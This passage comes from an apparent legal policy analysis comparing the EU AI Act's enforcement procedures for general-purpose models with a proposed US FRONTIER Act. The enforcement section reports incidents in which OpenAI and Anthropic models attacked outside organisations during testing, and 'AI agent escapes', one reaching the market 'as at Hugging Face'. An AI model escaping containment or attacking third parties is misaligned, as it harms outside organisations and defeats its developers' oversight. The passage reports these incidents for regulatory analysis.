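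The implementing regulation addresses part of that criticism once the Commission has opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can then require a company to justify each confidentiality claim document by document and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object, and the Commission must wait at least another week after a reasoned decision before disclosing anything. Those two weeks are short, but they give the company enough time to ask a court to intervene.

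Legal advice has less protection. EU law protects a company's correspondence with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, but not with its own in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010. An American developer might therefore have to hand over memos that would be privileged in the United States.

### Fewer rights against a withdrawal than a fine

*Article 93* lets the Commission request changes after an evaluation. It can require measures to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Oddly, the text does not require an evaluation before a withdrawal, the harshest measure, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate", like any other measure. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission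 may then make those commitments binding.

Developers' procedural rights come from an older product-safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a one-sentence rule that applies Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) to providers of general-purpose models. The authority must state the exact grounds for a decision, explain how to challenge it, and give the company at least ten working days to be heard before deciding. In urgent cases the hearing can take place after the decision, "as soon as possible", with no fixed deadline.

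| | Measure, including withdrawal | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent | At least 21 days |
| Form | Not specified | In writing, up to 50 pages plus evidence |
| Access to the Commission's file | Not specified | Yes, after preliminary findings |

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a general right to see their own file, so a developer facing withdrawal of its model could still ask for access. But it would have to argue for that access, which the implementing regulation gives only to companies facing a fine, even though losing the European market could cost it far more than a fine.

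The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a *prima facie* finding, one that stands unless rebutted, that the developer broke the AI Act. This power is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's in one respect, because it requires an apparent breach as well as a dangerous model. But the order has no maximum length, while a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act ends by day 45.

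A developer could also question the legal basis for interim measures. The articles on general-purpose models do not mention them, and they authorise the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", not new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model. No court has ruled on this question. Congress can avoid the same dispute by putting any emergency power in the statute itself.

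### Fines and the courts

Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, which the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would reach after 600 days. Unlike that running total, the EU maximum is fixed from the start, so a company that disputes a request in good faith knows the most it can lose. The article also mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount of a fine, but it never clearly authorises them.

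The Commission must first send its preliminary findings to the developer, which then replies in writing. In EU competition cases, companies can also request an oral hearing, and an independent hearing officer settles disputes over access to the file. The AI rules provide for neither, so the Commission settles those disputes itself.

The access rules are the most useful part of the regulation for a US drafter. The developer receives redacted versions of the documents mentioned in the findings. A small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, provided they don't share its contents with the developer. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. The file excludes the Commission's and the scientific panel's internal documents, and the regulation does not specify whether the evaluators' raw outputs count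 as internal. If they do, a developer would have trouble checking the score behind a fine.

A developer can challenge any Commission decision under the Act in the EU courts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means they can replace the Commission's judgment with their own and cancel, reduce or increase a fine. That review can be thorough but very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the EU's General Court did not annul the fine until 2022.

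### Enforcement since August

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation under Article 92 and had used only its power to request information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them. Some requests covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and others covered the content used in training.

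The documents were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. That label could mislead a company. According to Mondaq, nobody has to answer a "simple" request under the Act's rules for certain AI systems, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to reply. A US order should state on its first page whether an answer is compulsory.

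In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models attacked outside organisations during tests. It had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*, from the Chinese site IT之家. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission received the replies on 24 November.

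Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that formal proceedings were expected in December or January, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The companies may dispute whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as at Hugging Face. Under that reading, the Act applies only after containment has failed. The Commission also has an argument under Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that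 arise during development. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could breach this duty. American sponsors could prevent the same dispute by stating that their bill covers internal use and testing.

The Commission's capacity to test models is also uncertain. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that few of the office's staff worked on AI safety. In September the Commission was still building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Requesting information does not require such environments, which may help explain why the Commission has not gone beyond information requests.

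Critics disagree about the direction of reform. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight, which they argue could keep up with changing practice. Some members of the European Parliament instead consider the EU's rules inadequate, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Because no evaluation has been completed, neither side can yet show how the testing power works in practice.

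### What Congress could copy

Several of these rules would work in any legal system. Congress could adopt four of them almost word for word: the technical terms for access, the 12-month check on experts' contracts, the confidential group of outside advisers, and the two-week procedure for disputed secrets. It could also cap fines as a percentage of revenue. Binding commitments resemble the consent orders American agencies already negotiate.

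The EU's reliance on review after the event is harder to transfer to the United States, where the Supreme Court's hotel-register ruling is an obstacle to inspecting an ordinary business before any court review. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not need a judge's approval before inspecting a railway company's offices, because the courts could review the inspection fully afterwards. The court annulled two of the three inspection decisions because officials had been briefed beforehand about a separate complaint outside the scope of the first inspection. A challenge in the EU courts does not suspend an access decision unless a judge orders a suspension.

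Full court review of fines also depends on the EU's institutions, because it compensates for the Commission's power to investigate a company, judge it and set the penalty. An American agency that did all three would face a constitutional problem under *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem by leaving fines to a court.

The EU treaties also back the duty of secrecy with a remedy, since anyone can sue the EU for damage its institutions unlawfully cause. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had informed on the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, because documents the Commission had given the company helped identify him. A developer whose secrets leaked from the AI Office could bring the same kind of claim. In the United States, the developer would need a statute that lets it sue, so Congress would have to create an equivalent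 remedy.
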